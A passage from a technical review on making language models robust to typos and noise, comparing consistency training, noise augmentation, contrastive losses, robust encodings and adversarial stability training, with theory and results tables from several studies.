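| Clean | Every word misspelled | 30.5 | 28.5 | 32.6 |
| 10% of words misspelled | Every word misspelled | 65.7 | 68.9 | 61.4 |
| Every word misspelled | Every word misspelled | 79.7 | 81.2 | 73.4 |

Misspelling a tenth of the tagger's training words raised the FastText score by 35 points and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.2 points. At $\alpha = 0.05$, adding the spelling loss raised the FastText score by another 3 points, but without noisy training the loss lowered it by 2. Almost all of the robustness therefore came from noise augmentation. The test is extreme, and the scores do not change smoothly with $\alpha$, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

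Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, apply the idea to BERT. They train a small network to produce a vector from a word's spelling, using the correct word's embedding as the target when the word is corrupted. Whenever BERT's tokenizer splits a word, this single vector replaces all the pieces before the first attention layer, where the model begins to combine information from different tokens. Each word then occupies one position, so a typo inside it no longer changes the sequence length. The method improved FastText and BERT by about 1.4 to 6.8 percentage points on noisy text. Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, also report making a model more resilient to misspellings without retraining it.

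A model can also build its word vectors from characters, as *CharacterBERT* (2020) does. On a medical inference test, CharacterBERT scored about 5 points higher than BERT when 40% of the tokens were misspelled, but less than 1 point higher on clean text. Adding misspellings to the training data still made CharacterBERT more robust, as it did BERT, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

### A frozen encoder as the teacher

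Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, work with whole sentences. They start from LASER, an encoder that turns sentences in many languages into vectors of 1,024 numbers. LASER stays frozen as the teacher $T$, and a new encoder called RoLASER is the student $S$. The teacher reads the clean sentence and the student reads the noisy copy:

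$$\mathcal{L} = \|S(\tilde x) - T(x)\|^2.$$

The training data were two million English sentences with artificial typos, abbreviations, slang and spacing errors. About 28% of the sentences stayed unchanged, so the student also learned to encode clean text. Teacher and student use different tokenizers, but their representations can still be matched because each encoder pools its output into one vector.

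A frozen teacher also prevents collapse without any labels. If the student gave every sentence the same vector, the best choice would be the average of the teacher's vectors, and the loss would still equal their variance.

With a frozen teacher, however, the consistency loss is noise augmentation with a vector, $T(x)$, as the target instead of a label. The training task differs from augmentation only if the clean side is the student's own output, which changes during training. RoLASER's results therefore cannot show whether an explicit consistency term is better than augmentation.

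The RoLASER results do show that the target works. One test measured how often an encoder failed to match a sentence containing keyboard typos to its clean version among many candidates, including decoys with altered names or numbers. The error rate was 19.6% for LASER and 7.1% for RoLASER. On a standard test of sentence similarity with mostly clean text, the two scored almost the same (69.8 for LASER and 69.6 for RoLASER). Some of the improvement may come from RoLASER's architecture, since it has more than twice as many parameters as LASER and starts from a pretrained language model.

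### Clean and noisy copies as a positive pair

When the encoder in training produces both vectors and there is no task loss, something else has to prevent collapse. Contrastive training uses other sentences for this. The clean text and its noisy copy form a positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch serve as negatives. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, use this form for sentences with replaced, deleted or masked words, and the same formula works for typos. For a batch of $B$ sentences with clean vectors $z_i$ and noisy vectors $\tilde z_i$, all scaled to length 1, the loss for sentence $i$ is

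$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\tilde z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(z_i\cdot\tilde z_j/\tau)}.$$

This is the ordinary classification loss for identifying which of the $B$ noisy sentences is the copy of sentence $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Heydari and colleagues also apply the formula in the opposite direction, from noisy to clean, and average the two losses.

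Their settings, $B = 512$ and $\tau = 0.07$, show why negatives prevent collapse. If all vectors are identical, every candidate is equally likely and the loss is ln 512, about 6.24. If each clean vector equals its noisy copy and is at right angles to all the others, the loss is about 0.0003. A squared distance alone would be zero in both cases.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\,z_i\cdot\tilde z_i$, so the contrastive loss can be rewritten as

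$$\ell_i = \frac{\|z_i-\tilde z_i\|^2}{2\tau} + \ln\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(z_i\cdot\tilde z_j/\tau) - \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

The first term is an ordinary consistency loss on the two vectors. The second rises with the similarity between the clean vector and all the noisy vectors in the batch, so minimizing it pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. *SimCSE* (2021), which trains sentence encoders contrastively, calls the corresponding properties alignment (paired vectors are close) and uniformity (the vectors spread evenly over the sphere).

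The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so training can rotate all of them together without changing the loss. A classifier trained on the old vectors may then need retraining, whereas a frozen teacher keeps the vectors where they were. The contrastive loss also has little effect once clean and noisy vectors are close, even if they don't fully match. With the same settings, a similarity of 0.8 between them already gives a loss of about 0.006 if the negatives are at right angles.

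Harder negatives force the model to match clean and misspelled representations more closely. In their word-level version of this loss, Chen and colleagues add negatives that look similar to the original word but differ in meaning, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling". In search, *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) uses misspelled versions of a question as positives and other questions as negatives.

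### What noisy pairs and noisy text changed

Tao and colleagues trained two BERT sentence encoders with the same contrastive loss. For one of them, they replaced half of the positive pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and a copy with character noise. They measured how well the similarity between sentence vectors agreed with human ratings. With noise on 10% of characters, the ordinary encoder kept 52% of its clean score, while the encoder trained on noisy pairs kept 59%. The encoder trained on noisy pairs scored slightly lower on clean text.

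Only one of the two encoders was trained on typos, so the gain of 7 points may come from the noisy data rather than from the pairing. A fairer comparison would use noise augmentation, adding the same noise to one sentence of an ordinary positive pair. The design may also explain the drop in performance on clean text, since the encoder with noisy pairs was trained on only half as many ordinary pairs.

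Replacing subword tokens with characters as the input helped more. In another experiment by the same researchers, four encoders received identical contrastive training without typos. CANINE, which reads single characters, retained 70% of its clean score at the same noise rate, while the three encoders with subword tokenizers retained an average of 53%.

The experiments on large language models continued training the upper layers on noisy text, without a consistency loss, and compared next-token predictions for clean and noisy input. Training on text with character noise lowered the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these predictions from 0.30 to 0.17 at a 10% noise rate. Ordinary training on noisy text thus removed over 40% of the discrepancy that a consistency loss is meant to reduce.

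Training on text with missing words lowered the divergence on character noise to 0.17 as well, although these models were not trained on misspellings. The two averages cover different sets of models (nine and six), but the result suggests that much of the gain did not come from learning how misspelled words relate to correct ones. A control with the same amount of further training on clean text would show whether noise was needed.

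Closer agreement between predictions did not always improve accuracy. In a related experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to follow instructions, with and without character noise in the training prompts. Each cell gives the accuracy after training without noise, then after training with it.

| Model and task | Clean test | 10% of characters | 30% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
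| 1.5 billion parameters, news topics | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news topics | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, film reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases, although the paper describes it as essentially unchanged. Noisy training helped in all four cases at the 30% noise rate, which garbles most words. At 10%, it helped in two and hurt in two.

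### Making the input identical

A consistency loss teaches invariance from examples, and only approximately. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, instead remove the differences before the text reaches the model. A fixed function replaces each word with a code that most of its typos share. They then train BERT on the coded text in the ordinary way. When the clean text and the noisy copy have the same codes, the model receives identical input and must give identical predictions.

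Different words can share a typo. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If all words that share a typo have the same code, a typo rarely changes the code, but chains of shared typos can also merge words such as "at" and "about". Giving every word its own code preserves meaning, but some typos will then lead to the wrong word. Jones and colleagues group the 100,000 most frequent words to balance stability, which means typos don't change the code, with fidelity, which means the code preserves meaning.

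The system was tested against an attacker who may make one edit in every word but can't change the first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million possible versions under these rules. The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks.

| System | Clean text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with noise augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% |
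| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Robust encodings, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% figure covers practically every permitted combination of typos, because each sentence has few possible codes and the researchers could check them all. The other systems were tested with only a limited search for harmful typos, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than reported. Noise augmentation, with four random noisy copies of each sentence, offered little protection against typos chosen to cause errors.

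The encodings lose 10.1 points on clean text, which is hard to justify for ordinary typing errors. They reached 83.1% on clean film reviews, less than unprotected BERT scored on text with one random typo per ten words in experiments by Tang and colleagues. The comparison across two studies is rough, but it suggests that the encodings are worthwhile mainly against attackers or in very noisy text.

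The most invariant version, which grouped all words with shared typos, did worse than the less invariant one both under attack (70.0%) and on clean text (72.7%). A learned method must also balance stability against detail, but it can use context. These encodings treat each word separately, so they can't use the neighbouring words in "my aut and uncle" that make "aunt" the obvious reading.

The conflict nearly disappears if an attacker may only rearrange the inner letters of a word, because a code based on the first letter, the last letter and the sorted inner letters never changes. With such codes, accuracy was 81.4% both on clean text and under attack, compared with 15.7% under attack for ordinary BERT.

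### Do matching representations guarantee matching predictions?

Identical representations guarantee identical predictions only if the rest of the model receives no other information about the text. This is true for a classifier that uses only a single pooled vector, but not for a translation decoder that uses every token's hidden state, since those states can differ even when their average is the same.

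Training usually leaves some distance between the vectors, and its effect depends on the layers above. Suppose a linear classifier chooses between classes $a$ and $b$ with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$. Replacing the clean vector $h$ with the noisy vector $\tilde h$ changes the gap between the two logits by

$$\big|(w_a-w_b)\cdot(h-\tilde h)\big| \le \|w_a-w_b\|\,\|h-\tilde h\|.$$

If the two lengths on the right are 10 and 0.1, the gap can change by up to 1. That could reverse a prediction of 70% to 30%, where the gap is 0.85, but not one of 99% to 1%, where it is 4.6. If the loss is applied at a language model's middle layer, the many layers after it can enlarge the remaining difference.

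The size of the loss can also be misleading. If a model halves all its hidden vectors and doubles the weights applied to them, its predictions stay the same but the squared distance falls to a quarter. Scaling the vectors to length 1 prevents this. A loss on the vectors also penalises differences at right angles to $w_a - w_b$, which have no effect on the choice between the classes. Tao and colleagues found that the geometry of middle layers varied widely between families of language models, but that this variation did not correspond to how robust their outputs were.

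The clean and noisy vectors may agree closely and still work poorly for the task. Nishimwe and colleagues trained a second student that reads characters instead of subword tokens. The first three rows of the table come from Reddit sentences and their corrected versions.

| Measure | LASER | RoLASER | Character-based student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between clean and noisy vectors | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
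| Distance between the model's clean vectors and LASER's | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Searches that found the wrong sentence | 4.06% | 2.34% | 3.80% |
| Score for recognising paraphrases among tweets | 59.6 | 60.7 | 55.3 |

The character-based student had the smallest distance between clean and noisy text but the worst score on paraphrases. Its clean and noisy vectors were close to each other but far from the teacher's. Two vectors that are both close to the teacher's must also be close to each other, but the reverse is not true. The researchers suspect that long character sequences are hard to pool into one vector and that this student needed more training.

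In a more extreme case, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of trained models on pairs of clean and noisy text. The measure of noise robustness improved, but accuracy on the actual tasks fell to nearly zero. With a learning rate ten times lower, the models kept their accuracy on clean text, but robustness on film reviews rose by only 5 to 8 points.

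## Why might consistency training learn more than augmentation from the same noisy copies?

When a model classifies the clean text confidently and correctly, the two losses have nearly the same gradient on the noisy copy. A consistency loss can still have an advantage if it makes better use of limited labels. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) compare augmentation and consistency training on the same examples and altered copies. They prove that, for linear regression, consistency training never has a larger expected error than augmentation, as long as the alterations leave the label unchanged.

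### The linear setting and the theorem

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ features. The $N$ training examples have labels $y_i = w^*\cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $w^*$ holds the correct weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random labelling error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each example has $K$ altered copies $\tilde x_{ij}$, which share its label and therefore its labelling error, so they add inputs but no new information about the labels.

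An alteration is label-invariant if $P(y\,|\,x) = P(y\,|\,\tilde x)$, so that the original and the copy have the same distribution of labels. In the linear model, this means that $w^*\cdot x = w^*\cdot\tilde x$. The consistency weight can then be as large as one likes, and in the limit the consistency loss becomes a constraint:

$$\min_w \sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_i = w\cdot\tilde x_{ij}\ \text{ for all } i, j.$$

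Augmentation instead minimises

$$\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \sum_{i,j} (w\cdot\tilde x_{ij} - y_i)^2.$$

Let $d_{\text{aug}}$ be the number of independent directions in which the copies differ from their originals. The error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of $w^*$, over originals and copies. If the augmented data determine a unique solution, the expected errors are

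$$E_{\text{cons}} = \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad E_{\text{aug}} = \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad 0\le d'\le d_{\text{aug}}.$$

Each weight that least squares estimates from noisy labels adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the error. The constraint removes the $d_{\text{aug}}$ perturbed directions without using labels, leaving only $d-d_{\text{aug}}$ weights to estimate. Augmentation still estimates all $d$ weights, and $d'$ measures how much labelling error remains in the perturbed directions.

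For a single perturbed feature $s$ that is uncorrelated with the others, the paper's formula for $d'$ reduces to

$$d' = \frac{\sum_i \big(s_i + \sum_j \tilde s_{ij}\big)^2}{(1+K)\,\sum_i \big(s_i^2 + \sum_j \tilde s_{ij}^2\big)}.$$

If the copies' values cancel the original value, $d'$ is zero and augmentation does as well as consistency training. Yang and colleagues simulated a problem with 50 examples and 30 features, five of which affect the label. Their copies doubled some of the other 25 features and reversed the sign of the rest. By the formula above, a doubled feature adds 0.9 to $d'$ and a reversed one adds nothing. With $\sigma = 1$, consistency training has an expected error of 0.1. Augmentation would have the same expected error if the copies reversed all 25 features, but about 0.55 if they doubled them all. The simulated errors matched the theorem.

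### One feature for meaning and one for spelling

Suppose a linear model predicts film ratings from two features. The first, $u$, is 1 if the review praises the film and −1 if it criticises it. The second, $s$, is 1 if the review has an even number of letters and −1 if the number is odd. The correct weights are 1 for $u$ and 0 for $s$. A generator makes each noisy copy with one edit, which is equally likely to be an insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. Insertions and deletions reverse the sign of $s$, while substitutions and swaps don't change it.

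| Review | $u$ | $s$, clean | $s$, noisy copy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 (insertion) | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 (deletion) | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 (swap) | −0.6 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 (substitution) | −1.2 |

The ratings contain labelling errors, and the reviews with an even number of letters have the higher ratings by chance. So training on clean text alone gives spelling a weight of (1.4 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.2)/4 = 0.3.

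With augmentation, reviews 1 and 2 no longer affect the spelling weight, because each appears once with $s = 1$ and once with $s = -1$. Reviews 3 and 4 still do, so the weight is (−1.2 + 2.4)/8 = 0.15. One extra letter therefore changes the predicted rating by 0.3.

Consistency training with weight $\alpha$ and a squared difference between predictions sets the spelling weight $w_s$ to minimise $(w_s - 0.3)^2 + 2\alpha w_s^2$, which gives $w_s = 0.3/(1+2\alpha)$. This is 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the same as for augmentation, and 0.014 at $\alpha = 10$, and it approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows. All three methods give the meaning feature its correct weight of 1.

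In this example $d' = 0.5$, so augmentation has an expected error of $1.5\sigma^2/N$, compared with $\sigma^2/N$ for strict consistency. The next table shows the typical size of the false spelling weight over many random samples, with $\sigma = 0.5$. That size is $\sigma/\sqrt N$ for clean training and about $\sigma/\sqrt{N(1+K)}$ for augmentation with $K$ independently drawn copies.

| Labelled reviews | Clean text only | Augmentation, 1 copy | Augmentation, 99 copies | Strict consistency |
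|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 250,000 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0 |

More labels close the gap because the labelling errors average out. More copies also close it because randomly reversing $s$ breaks the accidental link between spelling and ratings. Training on 25 reviews with 99 copies each gives as small a false weight as training on 2,500 reviews without copies.

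Yang and colleagues find a similar pattern for a two-layer network, although they compare bounds there rather than exact errors. If each example has one copy and the copies perturb all but one of the $d$ directions, the bound for consistency training shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, regardless of $d$. The bound for augmentation shrinks as $\sqrt{d/N}$, and additional copies lower it.

### Typos that change the label

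Swapping two letters turns "form" into "from", and the result is a valid word with a different meaning. If such typos change the correct prediction, the first theorem no longer applies. The second theorem by Yang and colleagues covers this case. It can be written as

$$E_{\text{cons}} \le \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 T}{N}}, \qquad E_{\text{aug}} \ge \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{cN} + B^2.$$

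Here $C$ measures how much the alterations change the correct prediction, and $B^2$ is the error augmentation makes by fitting labels that no longer match their inputs. $T$ and $c$ depend on how the originals and copies are distributed. With more data, the bound on the left goes to zero, but $B^2$ remains. Consistency training fits labels only on clean text, so it can recover the correct model weights if the weight on the consistency loss falls as the data grow. The bound holds when that loss weight is well chosen, and in the proof it is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

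To apply this to typos, let a feature be 1 if a text contains "form" and −1 if it contains "from", with a correct weight of 1. Suppose typos swap the two words in 10% of the noisy copies. With unlimited data, augmentation learns a weight of 0.9, the average of 1 from the clean texts and 0.8 from the copies. Consistency training minimises $(w-1)^2 + 0.4\alpha w^2$, so it learns $w = 1/(1+0.4\alpha)$.

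| Training | Weight on "form" versus "from" |
|---|---|
| Clean text only | 1.00 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.90 |
| Consistency, α = 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Consistency, α = 1 | 0.71 |
| Consistency, α = 10 | 0.20 |

Consistency training preserves the distinction better than augmentation only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.28. A large $\alpha$ makes the model ignore differences that matter in clean text. Setting $\alpha = 10$ almost removed the false spelling weight in the film example, but it also removes four fifths of a useful weight. Engineers normally set one $\alpha$ for all typos, so they have to balance removing false weights against keeping useful ones.

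The second theorem also measures error only on clean text, but a model meant to handle typos has to work on misspelled text too. If the writer meant "form" and typed "from", the original label is still right for the misspelled text. On an equal mixture of clean texts and such noisy copies, the best weight for this feature is 0.9, because "from" sometimes stands for "form". The lower weight that counts as bias on clean text is therefore partly justified on noisy text.

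A model that uses context can often avoid the conflict. "Please fill in the from" has only one sensible reading, so the model can learn to treat this "from" as "form" without confusing the two words elsewhere. But if a typo turns "I would not recommend it" into "I would now recommend it", the sentence contains no sign of the error. A consistency loss pulls the predictions for these opposite statements together, while augmentation trains the model to label "I would now recommend it" as negative. A typo generator could reject edits that produce dictionary words, but then the model would get no practice with typos like "from" for "form".

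### What the image experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, using 10,000 labelled pictures. They altered the copies with random operations such as rotation and colour changes. The consistency loss was the distance between the predictions for the original and the copy. Accuracy was 62.82% without altered copies, 69.40% with augmentation, and 70.56% with consistency training at the best weight for the consistency loss, so augmentation alone achieved 85% of consistency training's improvement.

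Consistency training scored 70.56% and 70.52% with consistency loss weights of 5 and 10, but only 68.63% at 1 and 68.65% at 20, both below augmentation. The paper reports no similar search for the best weight on the augmented copies, so part of consistency training's advantage may come from tuning.

Dong's (2023) dissertation, *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees*, includes this work and adds a comparison with different amounts of labelled data. The table combines the results, all averaged over five runs with a consistency weight of 10.

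| What varied | Setting | Augmentation | Consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per picture in each step | 1 | 67.92% | 70.06% | +2.14 |
| | 3 | 69.04% | 70.77% | +1.73 |
| | 7 | 69.25% | 70.74% | +1.49 |
| | 15 | 69.30% | 70.31% | +1.01 |
| Labelled pictures | 1,000 | 31.11% | 33.59% | +2.48 |
| | 10,000 | 68.89% | 70.71% | +1.82 |
| | 20,000 | 76.79% | 76.86% | +0.07 |
| Operations per copy | 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% | +2.10 |
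| | 2 | 69.32% | 70.65% | +1.33 |
| | 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% | +0.04 |
| | 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% | −0.71 |

As the theory predicts, consistency training's advantage shrinks with more copies and more labels. It had practically disappeared at 200 labelled pictures per class. In the last four rows, augmentation worked best with stronger alterations than consistency training did. When each method uses its best number of operations, the difference is only 0.7 points.

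One CIFAR-100 result does not fit the linear explanation. The program drew new alterations for every batch, and training went through the labelled pictures about 210 times, so even with one copy per step the network trained on about as many versions of each picture. In the film example, that many copies would nearly eliminate the difference, but on CIFAR-100 the difference was still 2.14 points. Perhaps a deep network can memorise labelling errors that a linear model would average out, or perhaps the untuned weight made augmentation perform worse.

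The results for label-changing alterations are mixed. With ten operations per copy, consistency training did worse than augmentation, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it was enforcing agreement between pictures whose true labels differed. Dong also tried 100 operations, which distort a picture severely. With these copies, augmentation scored 61.35%, less than training without any copies, while consistency training scored 63.73%, 64.30% and 64.00% at weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. As the second theorem suggests, consistency training could still learn something from copies that were harmful as labelled examples.

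In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019), Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff compared stability training with augmentation on full-sized photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a network from random weights for 30 passes through clean photographs, then for 10 more with one of the two methods. Augmentation replaced a photograph with a distorted copy either always or half of the time. The distortions included pixel noise, JPEG compression, shrinking, rotation and cropping.

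Laermann and colleagues report that when training and testing used the same distortion, the best stability-trained model performed best in the practical range for every distortion. Their detailed results are more mixed. For Gaussian pixel noise, augmentation without clean photographs did better at the strength they had chosen as practical, but worse at other strengths. For rotations, the averaged KL divergence did best up to 30 degrees, and the ordinary KL divergence did considerably worse. Doubling the training time for augmentation, so that it processed as many images as stability training, improved its best result only slightly.

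They also tested adversarial changes, which alter each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Augmentation was hardly better than no protection, while stability training helped at every strength. But a third method, adversarial training, beat stability training at medium strengths. It is the closest equivalent of noise augmentation in this test, because it applies the task loss to the original and the altered image with equal weight, which is this article's noise augmentation objective at $\alpha = 1$.

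Stability training had its clearest advantage on distortions that were absent from training. After training on shrunken photographs, even the best augmented model was nearly 10% less accurate on JPEG images than a network trained with neither method, while stability training caused no such loss. Stability training with Gaussian noise gave the best results on every kind of noise tested, whereas augmentation always worked best when the training and test distortions matched. Neither method's benefits carried over from noise to geometric changes such as rotation. Stability training was also less sensitive to its settings, while augmentation with unfavourable settings could greatly reduce accuracy on clean photographs.

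This matters for typos because people make errors that a generator does not produce. But spelling has no perturbation as general as Gaussian noise. The nearest equivalent is probably a generator that applies all four edits throughout the text.

### How much of this applies to typos?

The linear theorem requires that typos leave the label unchanged and move the model's input only in directions that have no bearing on the label. At low noise rates, most typos meet the first condition, but the second may fail. "Doctor" alone has more than 300 misspellings one edit away, and word vectors typically have several hundred dimensions, so over a whole vocabulary the differences between correct and misspelled vectors could easily cover every dimension. Strict consistency would then force a linear model on those vectors to give every text the same prediction. A deep model can avoid this by mapping different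 spellings to similar states in its later layers, but the theorem does not cover that process.

Yang and colleagues have a result for deep classifiers, which assumes that the altered copies of different examples overlap. For any group of inputs that makes up at most half of a class, adding the other inputs that share a possible copy with it must enlarge the group by at least a fixed factor. Different sentences hardly ever share a misspelled copy, so the guarantee does not apply to typos.

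Labels are scarce for a team with 20 examples per class, but not for one with 25,000 labelled film reviews. Even in large collections, though, individual misspellings are rare. Suppose a linear model has separate weights for "doctor" and "doctro". Augmentation has to estimate the second weight from the few noisy copies that contain "doctro", while a consistency loss ties it to the weight for "doctor", which the model learns from every sentence with that word. This is the best argument for expecting consistency training to help on text even when labels are plentiful. Subword tokenizers weaken this argument because many misspellings share the same fragments, and augmentation can learn about those fragments from all of these misspellings together.

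In the linear case, the advantage is greatest when each example has only a few fixed copies, such as the four per sentence that Jones and colleagues used for their augmented BERT. It is smaller when a program draws new typos each time it revisits a sentence, because augmentation then has more and more copies from which to learn that spelling is irrelevant. But fine-tuning often stops after a few passes, which limits the number of copies even when the typos are always new.

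The linear theorem also assumes that the model learns every weight from the labelled examples. Laermann and colleagues deliberately started from random weights, but most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model. That model's training data probably included common misspellings, and fine-tuning usually changes the model only moderately, so it has less chance to learn accidental links between spelling and labels. The theory suggests only a small gain from consistency training for a pretrained model with thousands of labelled sentences and new typos in each pass. It predicts larger gains with few labels and few noisy copies, although results from some text experiments contradict this.

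## What has consistency training achieved in machine translation?

In machine translation experiments that separate the effect of a consistency loss from that of noise augmentation, the consistency loss rarely changed the score by more than one BLEU point in either direction. The linear theory predicts that a consistency loss will add little to noise augmentation when labels are plentiful, as they are in machine translation. Every training sentence has a full reference translation, and the experiments below used between 220,000 and more than 60 million sentence pairs. However, most of these models started from random weights, so a consistency loss should help them more than it would help a pretrained model.

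### Three losses and a discriminator

Cheng, Tu and colleagues applied stability training to translation in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They had replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym and found that about 70% of their system's translations changed. In one case, using a different Chinese word for "not afraid of" removed "difficulties" from the English output.

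Their method, adversarial stability training, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(x,\tilde x) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(\tilde x, y).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ is the ordinary translation loss on the clean sentence. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ is the translation loss on the noisy sentence and serves as the noise augmentation term. (The researchers mention the KL divergence between the two predictions as an alternative.) $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the consistency loss, which acts on the hidden states of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. The combined loss follows the adding design. The best weights were $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

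To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$, a second network called the discriminator reads the encoder's states for a sentence and estimates the probability $D$ that the sentence was clean. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\ln D(G(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[-\ln\big(1-D(G(\tilde x))\big)\big],$$

where $G$ is the encoder. The discriminator learns to make this loss small, and the encoder learns to make it large. Both can learn in a single backward pass. The program computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ as usual and updates the discriminator with it, but multiplies the gradient by −1 before it enters the encoder.

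Suppose each sentence has one state vector $h$, and the discriminator estimates the probability that the sentence is clean as $D = 1/(1+e^{-u\cdot h})$, which rises as $h$ moves along the direction $u$. For a noisy copy, the gradient of the loss on $h$ is $D\,u$. Reversing it moves the state by $+D\,u$, towards the clean side, while the reversed gradient for a clean sentence moves its state by $-(1-D)\,u$, towards the noisy side. Both versions move, as in a consistency loss without stop-gradient. The movement is smallest when the discriminator is most successful. If it gives a noisy copy a 1% probability of being clean, the state moves by only $0.01u$, compared with $0.5u$ at a probability of 50%.

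### Matching populations instead of pairs

The discriminator never has to decide whether a particular noisy copy belongs to a particular clean sentence. It only has to tell clean states from noisy ones. Let $P$ be the distribution of the encoder's states over all clean sentences and $Q$ the distribution over all noisy copies. The best possible discriminator assigns a state the probability $P/(P+Q)$ of being clean, and inserting this into the loss gives

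$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = 2\ln 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P, Q).$$

Against this ideal discriminator, the encoder reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and noisy populations. That divergence can be zero even if no sentence has the same state as its noisy copy. Suppose the encoder gives sentence A the state (1, 0) and sentence B the state (0, 1), but swaps the two states when the sentences contain typos. The two populations are identical, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, although both noisy sentences have the wrong state. The squared distance between the clean and noisy states would be 2 for each sentence.

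In the full objective, the noisy translation loss rules out such a mix-up, because the decoder has to produce the translation of A from the noisy copy of A. Without that loss, the reversed gradient does not directly prevent it. Training against the discriminator can still remove differences that all noisy copies share, such as a small shift of every state in one direction. The discriminator can learn to detect such a shift even though a squared distance would hardly penalise it.

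Cheng and colleagues report that the loss settled at about 0.68 and conclude that the discriminator could no longer distinguish the two kinds of state. A discriminator that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, for each sentence, so the plotted value is presumably the average of the formula's two terms. But a discriminator too weak to detect a remaining difference would produce the same value.

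### Most of the gain came from augmentation

The researchers trained a Chinese–English system with different combinations of the losses. They tested it on ordinary text without added noise.

| Losses used in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Clean translation loss | 41.38 |
| Clean translation loss and discriminator | 41.91 |
| Noisy translation loss | 42.20 |
| Clean and noisy translation losses | 42.93 |
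| All three | 43.57 |

Noise augmentation raised the score by 1.55 points, about 70% of the total gain, and the discriminator then added 0.64. The discriminator helped about as much with the noisy translation loss as without it (0.64 and 0.53 points), which is a little surprising because that loss already pulls the two outputs together.

The evidence for the 0.64-point difference is weak. The ablation reports scores on the validation set, which the researchers also used to choose the loss weights and the best version of each model. Scores fell by up to 7 points at the start of adversarial training and then oscillated, so picking the highest-scoring version tends to overstate a model's performance. Each row of the table gives a single score, with no measure of variation between runs.

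The noise was also unlike typos, which usually leave most of a word's letters in place. In one version of the method, the researchers replaced a fifth of the words in each sentence, choosing replacements with probability proportional to $e^{c}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two word vectors. They intended this to favour words with similar meanings, but $c$ is at most 1, so a close synonym with $c = 0.9$ is only about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as an unrelated word with $c = 0$. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, so if the program follows the printed formula, nearly all replacements are unrelated words, and the model has to infer the missing meaning from context.

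The other version left the words unchanged and added Gaussian noise to their embeddings. It gave better results on clean text, with gains of 2.0 to 3.3 points on five Chinese–English test sets. The gains were smaller from English to German (24.06 to 25.26) and from English to French (36.90 to 37.64).

Cheng and colleagues did not run the ablation on perturbed input. They tested the full method on sentences with up to five word-level changes, but compared it only with training on clean text. The numbers in brackets show how far each score fell from the same model's score on clean text.

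| Training | Clean text | 5 swaps of words | 5 replaced words | 5 deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.38 | 32.96 (−8.4) | 21.03 (−20.4) | 28.65 (−12.7) |
| All three losses, replaced words | 43.57 | 36.16 (−7.4) | 30.42 (−13.2) | 31.77 (−11.8) |
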